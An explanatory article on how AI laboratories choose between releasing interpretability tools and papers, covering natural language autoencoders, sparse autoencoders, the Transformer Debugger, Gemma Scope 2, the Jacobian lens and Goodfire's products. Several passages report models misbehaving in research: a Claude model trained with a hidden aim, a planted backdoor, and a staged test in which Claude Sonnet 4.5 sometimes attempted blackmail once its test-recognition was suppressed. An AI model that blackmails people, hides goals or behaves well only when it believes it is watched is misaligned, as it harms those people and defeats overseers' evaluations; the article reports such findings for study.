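# Releasing interpretability tools while withholding papers: how AI laboratories decide what to share

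## The parts of an interpretability result that can be released separately

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computation. A neural network works by arithmetic on a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the network does its task well. Nobody designs the resulting mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues from companies, universities and non-profit groups. They write that people understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. They say the field still has a long way to go by that standard.

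Much of this research happens inside AI laboratories, the companies that build large language models such as Anthropic's Claude. A laboratory can release some parts of a new result and withhold others, and what outsiders can do next depends on which parts they have. It can publish a paper (meaning here any public write-up of method, findings and evidence, peer-reviewed or not) without releasing the software. It can also release software without a paper, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it put the code of its Transformer Debugger online.

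### Activations, features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A language model processes text token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. Unlike the model's parameters, activations change with the input. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, its activations at the end of the first line may already contain information about the rhyme that will end the second, but a person can't understand that information by reading the numbers.

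Researchers can look at a single neuron, one number in the list, and ask what makes it go up. This often fails because a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to a recognisable concept and may spread over many neurons. For instance, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found a feature in Claude Opus 4.6 for numbers that end in 91, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

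Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's language models (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). The set can contain millions of features, too many for people to label by hand, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a pipeline that uses language models to label them.

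A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that together produce a behaviour. Before the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's testers gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code-running tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the mismatch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced which features had influenced the answer. An "ends in 91" feature, active from the question onward, had outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output.

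Researchers disagree about whether they need a second network to interpret a model. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, now has the working hypothesis that most neurons are interpretable as they are, and that researchers thought otherwise because of flawed architectures and weak tools. If he is right, access to the model itself matters more, and expensive add-ons such as sparse autoencoders matter less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed course, for different reasons, moving away from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely and towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

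### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a method for turning activations into plain English. The method starts from three copies of one language model, according to the company's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations. The activation verbalizer takes one activation and writes a short text about it. The activation reconstructor receives only that text and produces a list of numbers. If the numbers are close to the original activation, the text must have carried much of the activation's information.

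In symbols, let *h* be an activation, *z* the verbalizer's text and AR(*z*) the reconstructor's output. Training lowers the average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖², the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the mean activation. Guessing the mean every time scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

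Plain copies of the target model cannot do either job. A copy used as the verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The team therefore had another Claude model summarise snippets of text, then trained the verbalizer to produce those summaries from the matching activations and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This warm start brings the score to roughly 0.3 or 0.4. The team then trained the two together, using ordinary regression for the reconstructor and reinforcement learning for the verbalizer, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a closer reconstruction. The final versions in the paper score between 0.6 and 0.8.

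This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the evidence for the method comes from tests done after training. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote that explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then tended to rhyme on "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time. In another test, an automated auditor examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden aim. Anthropic reports that the auditor, without access to the training data, uncovered the aim in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new method and in less than 3% without it.

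The method has serious stated limitations, chiefly confabulation. One explanation of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme are more reliable than claims about its details, and that claims recurring over several tokens are more likely to be true, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about the input, which can be compared with the input itself, so the team looks for corroboration by other methods. The verbalizer is also a black box and could in principle infer things that the activation does not contain. Some information, such as the trigger of a backdoor planted in the model, may be impossible to put into words. Because the method generates about 500 tokens for each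 activation it reads, covering every token is impractical for transcripts much longer than ten thousand tokens.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but the text can still describe the activation wrongly, much as a library call number identifies a book without describing its plot. The mouse experiment partly answers this objection, because editing the text's meaning changed the model's output in the expected direction. However, it is a single example that worked about half the time, and it does not show that the rest of what the verbalizer writes is accurate.

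### What each part is worth without the others

Anthropic released the paper, the training code, trained components for several open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and a demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools. *NLA Models*, kitft's collection of the components on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a verbalizer and a reconstructor each for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. It has no version for Claude, the subject of the paper's main findings. The idea itself and access to the model under study bring the number of parts that can be released separately to six.

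*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, draws a distinction that helps to sort these parts. An AI model is both information, which people can store and copy, and a tool, which people can use. A developer who offers a model for download shares the information and cannot take it back. A developer who lets people use the model over the internet, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-3, shares only the use and can later end it. Ideas are harder to control than either. Shevlane observes that OpenAI had fine-grained control over what people did with GPT-3 but none over what other groups did with the insight that larger models perform better.

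The idea of a natural language autoencoder can be stated in one sentence: train one model to describe an activation and another to recover the activation from the description. Someone who has only that sentence does not know whether the method works, or that some runs degenerate into garbled text without a warm start. Keeping the idea secret would probably have achieved little, because a researcher named Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023.

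The paper adds the evidence and much of what a competent team needs to rebuild the method. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the published recipe to Qwen3-8B, a model outside Anthropic's set of four. A paper can also disclose facts about the model under study that the other parts of a release would not. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model was fixated on the user's supposed native language, and the team then found faulty training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language. An outsider would need both Claude's activations and its training data to reproduce a finding like that.

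Releasing code saves other researchers the engineering work. They can use Anthropic's library to train a new pair of components. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Neuronpedia's newsletter on the release, Lin and Chanin (2026) invite outsiders to do so and submit the results. The code reveals the idea and the settings, but not how often the finished verbalizer is wrong. Recreating code from a good paper takes skilled labour more than money, so withholding it is a weak barrier. Shevlane gives the example of Microsoft, which released its chatbot DialoGPT without the code for retrieving replies because it worried that some would be offensive, but users could find substitute code online.

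All of this requires reading the model's activations, which only someone who can run the model and look inside it can do. Anyone with enough hardware can do this with an open-weight model, but Claude's customers receive only text. Customer access can be insufficient even for experiments that need only text. When the instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers, Opus 4.6 tended to give an even number when asked for an odd one, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this result appears not to replicate on the public interface. The model is also by far the most expensive of the six pieces to recreate. Shevlane cites an estimate of around $5 million for the computation behind GPT-3, a 2020 model.

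A hosted interface lets people use a tool without their own hardware. On Neuronpedia's demonstration page, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a visitor can chat with Gemma-3-27B or Llama-3.3-70B, or load a prepared scenario such as the rhyming couplet, and read the verbalizer's explanation of chosen tokens. Researchers can also send requests through code. According to Lin and Chanin, the default limit is 120 requests an hour of up to 16 tokens each, or 1,920 tokens an hour. The interface shows how the tool behaves but little about how to build it. Once the components exist, recreating the interface mostly requires paying for servers. The host can tighten the limits or shut the interface down, but here that would do little to restrict access to the tool, because the same components are free to download.

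Those trained components take more computing to produce than any other piece except the model itself. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on two machines with eight of Nvidia's H100 processors each, or 576 processor-hours. Recipients can use the components without further training. kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, the information page for the smallest verbalizer, lists a score of 0.752 and a permissive licence. Outsiders have since made their own. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports a rise from 53% to about 78% of variance explained over 800 training steps. *gemma 4 e2b nla L23 ar v0 0 1* (2026) describes a pair for a much smaller model, made on a single consumer graphics card with 4 GB of memory. In a comparison on 50 examples, one of the two judges, a Claude model, preferred Anthropic's version for Gemma-3-27B.

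How much a trained component discloses about the model it reads depends on its design. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, announced another reading technique, the J++ lens, with a write-up, code, trained lenses and a demonstration. Each lens is just one linear map per layer. A verbalizer, by contrast, is a retrained copy of the whole target model, and a reconstructor is a retrained copy of its earlier layers. For Llama-3.3-70B, Hugging Face lists the verbalizer at 71 billion parameters and the reconstructor at 47 billion.

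Anthropic did not say in its announcement why it left out the Claude versions. One possible reason, inferred from the architecture, is that a public verbalizer for Opus 4.6 would be a modified but complete copy of Opus 4.6, whose parameters Anthropic does not publish. To let outsiders read Claude's activations without releasing those parameters, Anthropic would have to host the verbalizer itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

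## What laboratories have released and what they have kept back

Anthropic released almost all of its work on the natural language autoencoder except the versions that read Claude. Other laboratories, and Anthropic at other times, have made different choices. Some projects came out as both a tool and a paper, some as only one of the two, and some in neither form. One project can fit two of these categories, because a laboratory may release working tools for a small open model but only findings about its flagship model.

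### A tool without a paper: OpenAI's Transformer Debugger

In March 2024, OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people, released the code for its Transformer Debugger on GitHub. The tool helps researchers find out why a small language model chose one token over another. OpenAI demonstrated it on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model.

The introductory videos use a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", the model should continue with "Mary". A user can use the debugger to investigate why the model favours "Mary" over "John". The debugger identifies the components that contributed to the choice, which may be neurons, sparse autoencoder features or attention heads (the parts that carry information from one token to another). It shows a machine-written explanation of what activates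 each component most strongly, and traces the connections between components so that the user can piece together a circuit. The user can also investigate why an attention head attends to a particular token.

The user can test a guess by switching a component off and checking whether the output changes, all without writing code. Jan Leike, a co-author of Transformer Debugger, called it a quick and easy way "to discover circuits manually", according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases Transformer Debugger tool*.

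A copy of the README, the repository's introductory page, is available on ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software. It lists four parts:

- a web application that hosts the debugger and has pages of information about individual neurons, attention heads and autoencoder features
- a server that runs the model and supplies the application with data, some of it from public online storage
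- a simple code library that runs GPT-2 models and their autoencoders and captures activations
- collections of the text examples that activate each component most strongly

OpenAI released Transformer Debugger under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. In the README, OpenAI asks users to cite the code repository itself, as "Mossing, et al., 'Transformer Debugger', GitHub, 2024". The full citation entry lists eleven authors and gives GitHub as the publisher.

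Neither the README nor InfoQ's report explains why there is no paper. OpenAI may have decided to withhold one, but it's just as possible that the team never wrote one. The debugger combined two methods that already had public write-ups, and the README links to both: Anthropic's 2023 work on sparse autoencoders and OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 project in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. OpenAI released those explanations with code and visualisation tools. It also reported that just over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, meaning that by GPT-4's estimate they accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. The debugger's README has no comparable figure for how often the tool leads users to a correct circuit.

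The team was also losing people. Willison (2024), in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, noted in June that Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had left within the past month. There is no evidence that their departures ended a planned write-up, though departures can do so.

### Papers about models that outsiders cannot open

On 6 June 2024, OpenAI published an interpretability paper, and five of its nine authors had also worked on the debugger. The paper covers how to train and evaluate sparse autoencoders rather than the debugger itself.

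A sparse autoencoder's two training goals, an accurate reconstruction and few active features, pull against each other. Developers usually enforce the second goal with a penalty on the size of the feature values. The strength of that penalty needs tuning, and the penalty also shrinks the values of features that belong in the answer. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their autoencoder keeps the *k* largest feature values and sets all the others to zero:

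*z* = TopK(*W*enc(*x* − *b*))

*x̂* = *W*dec *z* + *b*

Here *x* is the activation, *z* is the list of feature values and *x̂* is the reconstruction. The autoencoder learns the two matrices *W* and the offset *b*. Training only has to minimise the squared error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², because *k* fixes the number of active features in advance.

The team used this recipe to train an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. They also published working rules that another laboratory could apply to its own model. For instance, the largest learning rate that works falls with the square root of the number of features. They used 61 classification tasks to test whether the autoencoders contained features that people would expect to find, and they checked whether switching off one feature had a narrow effect on the output. They also reported how much the autoencoder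 misses. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing.

OpenAI released its autoencoders for GPT-2 small in full, with code. For GPT-4, it released the paper and a visualizer, a website that shows passages of text that activate a chosen feature. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes one feature for phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. A visitor can read passages that activate this feature, but without the autoencoder and GPT-4's activations, they can't test it on a new sentence or change its value and see what GPT-4 does. OpenAI wrote that it hoped the paper would make it easier for researchers to train autoencoders at scale, but it did not explain why it withheld the GPT-4 autoencoder.

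A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it had found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its current models. This is the clearest case of a laboratory publishing a paper without a tool that outsiders could run. Neuronpedia lists autoencoders and related components from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, Goodfire and several university groups, but none for any Claude model. The autoencoder alone would have been of little use to outsiders, because it takes Claude's activations as input and they don't have access to those.

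Anthropic's paper was still useful to a competitor. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI adopted its definition of a dead feature, one that has not activated in 10 million tokens, and used its results as a benchmark. About 65% of the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest autoencoder were dead, compared with 7% in OpenAI's largest. OpenAI's researchers could make this comparison without access to Anthropic's autoencoder because they had their own frontier model to experiment on. A university group that read both papers would have learned the same methods but could only have applied them to a smaller, open model.

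### Tools released with papers

Since then, Anthropic has usually released code for open-weight models alongside its main findings about Claude. Circuit tracing is an early example. Its papers came out in March 2025 and the software followed on 29 May.

The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of some of the steps by which a model reached a particular output. It depends on transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder uses a few recognisable features to imitate what one part of the network does to the activations it receives, rather than reproducing those activations. Researchers can then calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output token, and the graph shows these contributions as links. Anthropic describes the result as partial, and researchers still have to test a suspected circuit by changing a feature's value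 and checking whether the output changes as expected.

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built the software library through the Anthropic Fellows programme, with two Anthropic researchers as mentors. Decode Research, which supports Neuronpedia, built the web interface. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the company and its partners had already used the library to study how two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, reason in multiple steps and handle several languages. They also posted graphs that they had not yet analysed and invited others to look for circuits in them.

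Anthropic's method could be used on Gemma partly because Google DeepMind had already paid to train the expensive component, the transcoders, for an earlier release called Gemma Scope. Anthropic justified releasing the library by citing an argument by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that understanding of AI lags far behind progress in capabilities. It also said it hoped to make language models easier for the broader community to study.

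In December 2025, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2*, a much larger set of trained components, with a technical paper. It covers every size of Gemma 3, the company's family of open-weight models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To make it, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total. Google DeepMind believed it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* still described it that way in September 2026, but gave no comparison of its own.

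*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by the team that made it, describes tools for ten models, a plain version and a chat-tuned version at each of five sizes. For every layer of every model, the team trained sparse autoencoders at three points, as well as transcoders. Users can choose between sets of about 16,000 and 262,000 features, and between stricter and looser limits on how many are active at once. Four layers of each model have more options, with up to a million features. For the two smallest sizes, the team also trained cross-layer transcoders, which can follow a computation that spreads over several layers.

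Few outside groups could afford to train the components in Google's newer Gemma Scope release, and the team advised users on which ones to choose. It recommended that most people who want to find or steer a particular concept start with a 262,000-feature autoencoder, and said those tracing circuits in a large model may prefer the smaller transcoders because the work becomes very computationally intensive. The new training method also fixed some flaws that researchers had found in the first Gemma Scope, which is still available for the older Gemma 2 models, according to Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation.

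Google DeepMind said it released the tools so that outside researchers could audit AI agents and speed up work on safety problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The release was the largest open one in the field, but the team wrote in its own post that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" and hoped that these would still be useful to others. The suite does not include components for Gemini, Google's flagship model, whose parameters are not public.

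Anthropic's Jacobian lens, released on 6 July 2026, needs far less computing. It produces a list of words that an activation makes the model more likely to use, now or later in the text. The formula in *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's code repository, is short:

lens(*h*) = unembed(*J h*), where *J* = E[∂*h*final / ∂*h*]

The activation *h* comes from a layer in the middle of the network. The matrix *J* records how much each number in the final layer changes when a number in *h* changes slightly, averaged over many pieces of text and over the current and later positions in each. Multiplying *h* by *J* gives an estimate of the typical effect of *h* on the final layer. The last step, unembedding, is how the model itself turns its final activations into a score for each possible token.

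In one example in the repository, the input is a face drawn in keyboard characters, with ^ as the nose. At that character, the lens returns "nose" in the middle layers, although the word does not appear in the prompt.

Researchers at Anthropic used the lens to change Claude's answers as well as to read its activations. They gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the lens showed "spider" partway through the network. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

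Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also describes a staged test that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 material it could use to blackmail an executive. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in the ordinary version of the test, but it sometimes did after the researchers suppressed the patterns associated with being in a test. According to the paper, the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. Anthropic also acknowledges that the lens is imperfect and can find only concepts that correspond to a single token.

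Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the blackmail experiment on Claude, because it requires changing the model's activations. Anthropic did release code that lets outsiders test the method on other models. The code comes with sets of prompts for replicating the experiments, and its Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use. Anthropic used 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each to make the paper's lenses, but about 100 are enough for a usable lens. The company also arranged an interactive demonstration on Neuronpedia and invited commentaries from outside experts. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model as part of his commentary.

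The repository is marked "Not maintained and not accepting contributions", so users will have to fix or improve the code themselves. This suits code meant to document a paper. The Transformer Debugger also seems to be unmaintained, though it has no such notice. When ecosyste.ms last checked the repository in April 2025, nobody had changed the code since 4 June 2024.

The matrices of a Jacobian lens for Claude would disclose much less about the model than a verbalizer would. They would also be of little use to outsiders, who have neither Claude's activations nor its unembedding step. The important thing Anthropic withheld in this case is access to the model, a choice its announcement did not discuss.

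### Goodfire's open and paid tools

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI earn their money from AI models, so they can give away interpretability tools, which are a sideline. Goodfire's open releases are closer to its main business, because it sells interpretability.

Goodfire's first product of this kind was Ember, a hosted service that let developers inspect and change features in Llama models. Goodfire called it the first hosted interface of its type, although Neuronpedia says it has run one since March 2024. McGrath writes in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* that, before launch, the company removed features connected with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. Safety researchers could ask for access to them, and Goodfire would consider each request.

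In January 2025, Goodfire publicly released the sparse autoencoders behind Ember, with the stated aim of accelerating interpretability research. Goodfire did not say in the announcement whether the downloadable versions had gone through the same filtering as Ember. It explained which layers the autoencoders read and how it tested them, by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate steered replies from 0 to 10, but it did not report the ratings. Readers therefore get a working component and an outline of the method but little evidence of quality, which puts the release somewhere between a tool with a paper and a tool without one. Goodfire later released another autoencoder, for the image generator SDXL-Turbo, alongside a public painting application, and presented the project as a fun and accessible demonstration of interpretability.

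By February 2026, Goodfire had built a larger platform for examining and changing models, which it used for its own research and for work with customers. Later that year it launched Silico, a commercial product that had also begun as an internal tool. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises a workspace for training and debugging, and an agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. Customers can use Silico to check whether predictions rest on real patterns or on accidents of the training data.

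Goodfire charges enterprise customers $1,000 a month per user for Silico, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to a podcast interview with Dan Balsam, Goodfire's technical chief. The company's consulting projects, in which its own engineers work with the customer, can easily cost over a million dollars. Goodfire also planned discounts and grants for safety researchers. According to the research and advisory firm Verdantix, individual researchers can download Silico for macOS, and companies can run a separate version on their own infrastructure. On its product page, Goodfire asks visitors to request access.

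Each of Goodfire's free autoencoders is a fixed component for one Llama model that a skilled person can build on. Silico packages the company's experimental know-how as a paid product that works on many models. Its reported purpose is to make that expertise available to more people than could afford a consulting project, though Goodfire also has an obvious commercial motive. The move from the autoencoders to Silico was not a switch from open to closed, since the autoencoders came from a commercial service and Neuronpedia still lists the 70B version.

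### Work released in neither form

If a laboratory publishes neither a tool nor a paper, outsiders may not learn that the work exists. The public record therefore undercounts such cases by an unknown amount. Silico would have been one of them while it was only an internal tool.

Companies sometimes mention work they have not yet described. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* set out a plan to use interpretability during training. In its example, a model trained on arithmetic written in pirate slang learns both the arithmetic and the slang. Researchers can use sparse autoencoder features to estimate which concepts each training step will strengthen, and they might then want to keep the arithmetic and discard the slang. Blocking the pirate features does not achieve this, because the model learns the slang another way. Goodfire wrote that "there are algorithms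 that allow this", but did not describe them.

At that point, outsiders had neither the algorithms nor a paper about them. But Goodfire did outline a related method for reducing a model's false statements, in which a small detector reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model and supplies the reward for training. It also listed the earlier public research that had inspired its work and promised demonstrations and papers over the following weeks. Most research spends some time announced but unpublished, so this would count as withholding only if the company decided not to publish.

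People can also suspect secrecy where there is none. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Balsam denied internet rumours of hidden research agendas at Goodfire. His denial is the best available evidence, but he is an interested party and outsiders cannot check what he said.

### The cases by date

"None given" in this table means that the release materials contain no reason. The laboratory may still have had one.

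| Date | Project | Released | Kept back or missing | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | OpenAI's Transformer Debugger: tool only | Code, support for GPT-2 autoencoders, example data, videos | A paper, if anyone wrote one | None given for the missing paper in the README copied by ecosyste.ms |
| May 2024 | Anthropic's features in Claude 3 Sonnet: paper only | Method and findings | The autoencoder and the model | Not known |
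| June 2024 | OpenAI's sparse autoencoders: both for GPT-2 small, paper only for GPT-4 | Paper, code, GPT-2 small autoencoders, visualizer for both models | GPT-4 autoencoder | OpenAI wanted to help researchers train autoencoders at scale; none given for what it kept |
| January 2025 | Goodfire's Llama autoencoders: tool with a short technical post | Autoencoders for two models, example notebooks | Test scores | Goodfire wanted to accelerate interpretability research |
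| March and May 2025 | Anthropic's circuit tracing: both | Papers, then a library and web interface for open-weight models | Tools that run on Claude | Anthropic wanted to make such research easier for others; none given for what it kept |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2: both | Technical paper, components for all Gemma 3 models, demonstration | Components for Gemini | Google DeepMind wanted to speed up work on safety; none given for what it kept |
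| February 2026 | Goodfire's algorithms for selective training: neither at that date | An essay with a partial outline | The algorithms and the evidence | Goodfire promised papers within weeks |
| May 2026 | Anthropic's natural language autoencoder: both | Paper, code, components for four open-weight models, demonstration | Components for Claude | None given for what it kept |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's Jacobian lens: both | Paper, code, prompts, demonstration, outside commentaries | Lenses for Claude and access to its activations | None given for what it kept |
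| 2026 | Goodfire's Silico: commercial tool | Paid access, with planned grants for safety researchers | Free general access | Wider access to Goodfire's expertise, as The Cognitive Revolution reports |

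## Why a laboratory might release a tool without its paper

OpenAI did not explain in its release materials for the Transformer Debugger why there was no paper, so any explanation of that case is a guess. A laboratory could have several reasons for releasing a tool without its paper, and outsiders could check for signs of some of them. For example, a paper that is only late will eventually appear, but one that would expose a company's best model may never come out.

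### Unfinished evidence

A team can release a tool as soon as it works, so that outsiders can start using it. A paper takes longer, because the team has to compare the method with alternatives, measure how often it fails and write up the results. If the team then moves on to other work without writing the paper, the tool will have no paper even though the laboratory withheld nothing.

Interpretability groups do release unfinished work. When Neuronpedia opened its code in March 2025, Lin wrote in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025) that the team wanted people to start tinkering as soon as possible. He thought the biggest risk was that poor documentation and structure would stop people from using the code.

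Goodfire has published findings ahead of the full evidence. Cammarata's essay on interpretable neurons reported a preliminary audit of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, in which about 90% of the units had one main function. It left details about much larger models to a companion paper. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, called the work solid but in some ways overstated, and warned that the apparent jump from 1.7% to 90% of neurons being interpretable relied on figures that were not directly comparable. A team that releases only software avoids this kind of dispute because it has not published a figure to challenge.

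The best evidence for this explanation would be a later paper reporting experiments run after the tool's release. A promise of a paper in the release notes would also support it. The public record contains neither for the Transformer Debugger, and its code appears to be unmaintained, so a delayed paper looks unlikely.

### Findings about a company's own model

An interpretability paper about a commercial model can disclose how the company built it. Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders, for instance, disclosed the faulty training data that led early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to reply in the wrong language. A competitor could learn something about the company's training data from such a finding, and a customer could learn about a defect. The company can release a tool that runs on an open-weight model without disclosing either.

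According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, Google DeepMind does not let researchers publish sensitive information about its Gemini models or comparisons that make Gemini look bad. The article does not name an interpretability paper that DeepMind blocked on these grounds.

A company that wants to keep details of its flagship model secret could still publish a paper about a different model. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 with a technical paper but no components for Gemini. Secrecy about a flagship model therefore explains missing results better than it explains a missing paper. It also doesn't explain the Transformer Debugger well, because OpenAI demonstrated that tool on GPT-2 small, a model anyone can download. Secrecy would be a better explanation if the team had made unpublished discoveries about a newer model, but there is no public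 evidence of that, though a statement from one of the authors could settle the question.

### Insights that could help competitors

A laboratory may worry that it will lose a commercial lead by publishing a paper, or that the paper will help everyone build more powerful AI before anyone can control it. Either worry can lead it to release the tool and withhold the paper.

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in a January 2026 interview that commercial pressure meant companies could no longer share some research as openly, which he called a shame but understandable (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He was talking about AI research in general, not about interpretability.

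Goodfire has an obvious incentive to guard its methods, although it has not given this as a reason for withholding anything. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026. They were paying partly for its methods of retraining a model by targeting specific parts of its inner workings. A competitor with a full account of those methods could offer customers the same service.

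The safety reason for withholding a paper depends on how much interpretability findings help people build more capable models, which researchers dispute. None of the laboratories in the table above gave this reason for withholding something.

Outsiders can get some idea of a company's motive from how long it withholds a paper and whom it shares the paper with privately. A commercial secret loses its value once rivals catch up, so a company with a commercial motive has little reason to withhold the paper after that. A company worried about safety would want to keep a dangerous insight from the public for longer, but would have good reason to share it privately with safety researchers, including those at rival companies. It might also avoid using the insight to strengthen its own models. This last sign is weaker, because a company worried about safety can sincerely believe that it will use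 the insight more carefully than its rivals would.

### Slow review and the rules at Google DeepMind

A team may finish the code and the paper together but wait longer for permission to publish the paper, because it contains claims about products and competitors that the company's reviewers may want to change. Code can have security and licensing problems, but it contains few statements that could embarrass the company.

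Google DeepMind is the best-known case of strict review. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced tougher vetting and more bureaucracy for papers. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community.

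None of these accounts mentions an exemption for safety work, and some of the reported restrictions would affect it directly. Nolan writes that the rules made it harder to publish studies that could expose weaknesses in products. ITdaily adds that DeepMind blocked some papers about vulnerabilities in other companies' AI systems to avoid appearing hostile.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, described similar problems a month before the newspaper's report. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic after seven years, partly because it had become considerably harder to get papers approved. He believed that research on security and flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and said DeepMind's leadership did not. He had kept publishing only by forcing papers through regardless of the rules. His publication list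 therefore made the process look easier than it was. He chose not to publish the details of his complaints, so outsiders can't tell which papers ran into trouble or why.

DeepMind still published safety work. In the same week as the newspaper's report, it released a 145-page paper in which it warned that human-level AI could arrive by 2030 and cause severe harm (Fortune, 2025). In December 2025, the head of its interpretability team gave a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), about two blog posts he had published the day before. He described the team's move from trying to understand models completely to work it could test on current ones. DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 and its technical paper the same month.

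DeepMind has published some safety papers, so it has no blanket ban on them, but that doesn't show that they are exempt from review. The published papers, which cover a warning about future AI, a change of research priorities and a set of tools for an open model, disclose little that a competitor could use against Gemini. DeepMind may review safety papers like any others and object mainly to those that expose a product. That would fit both Carlini's experience and the published papers, though nobody outside the company can confirm it.

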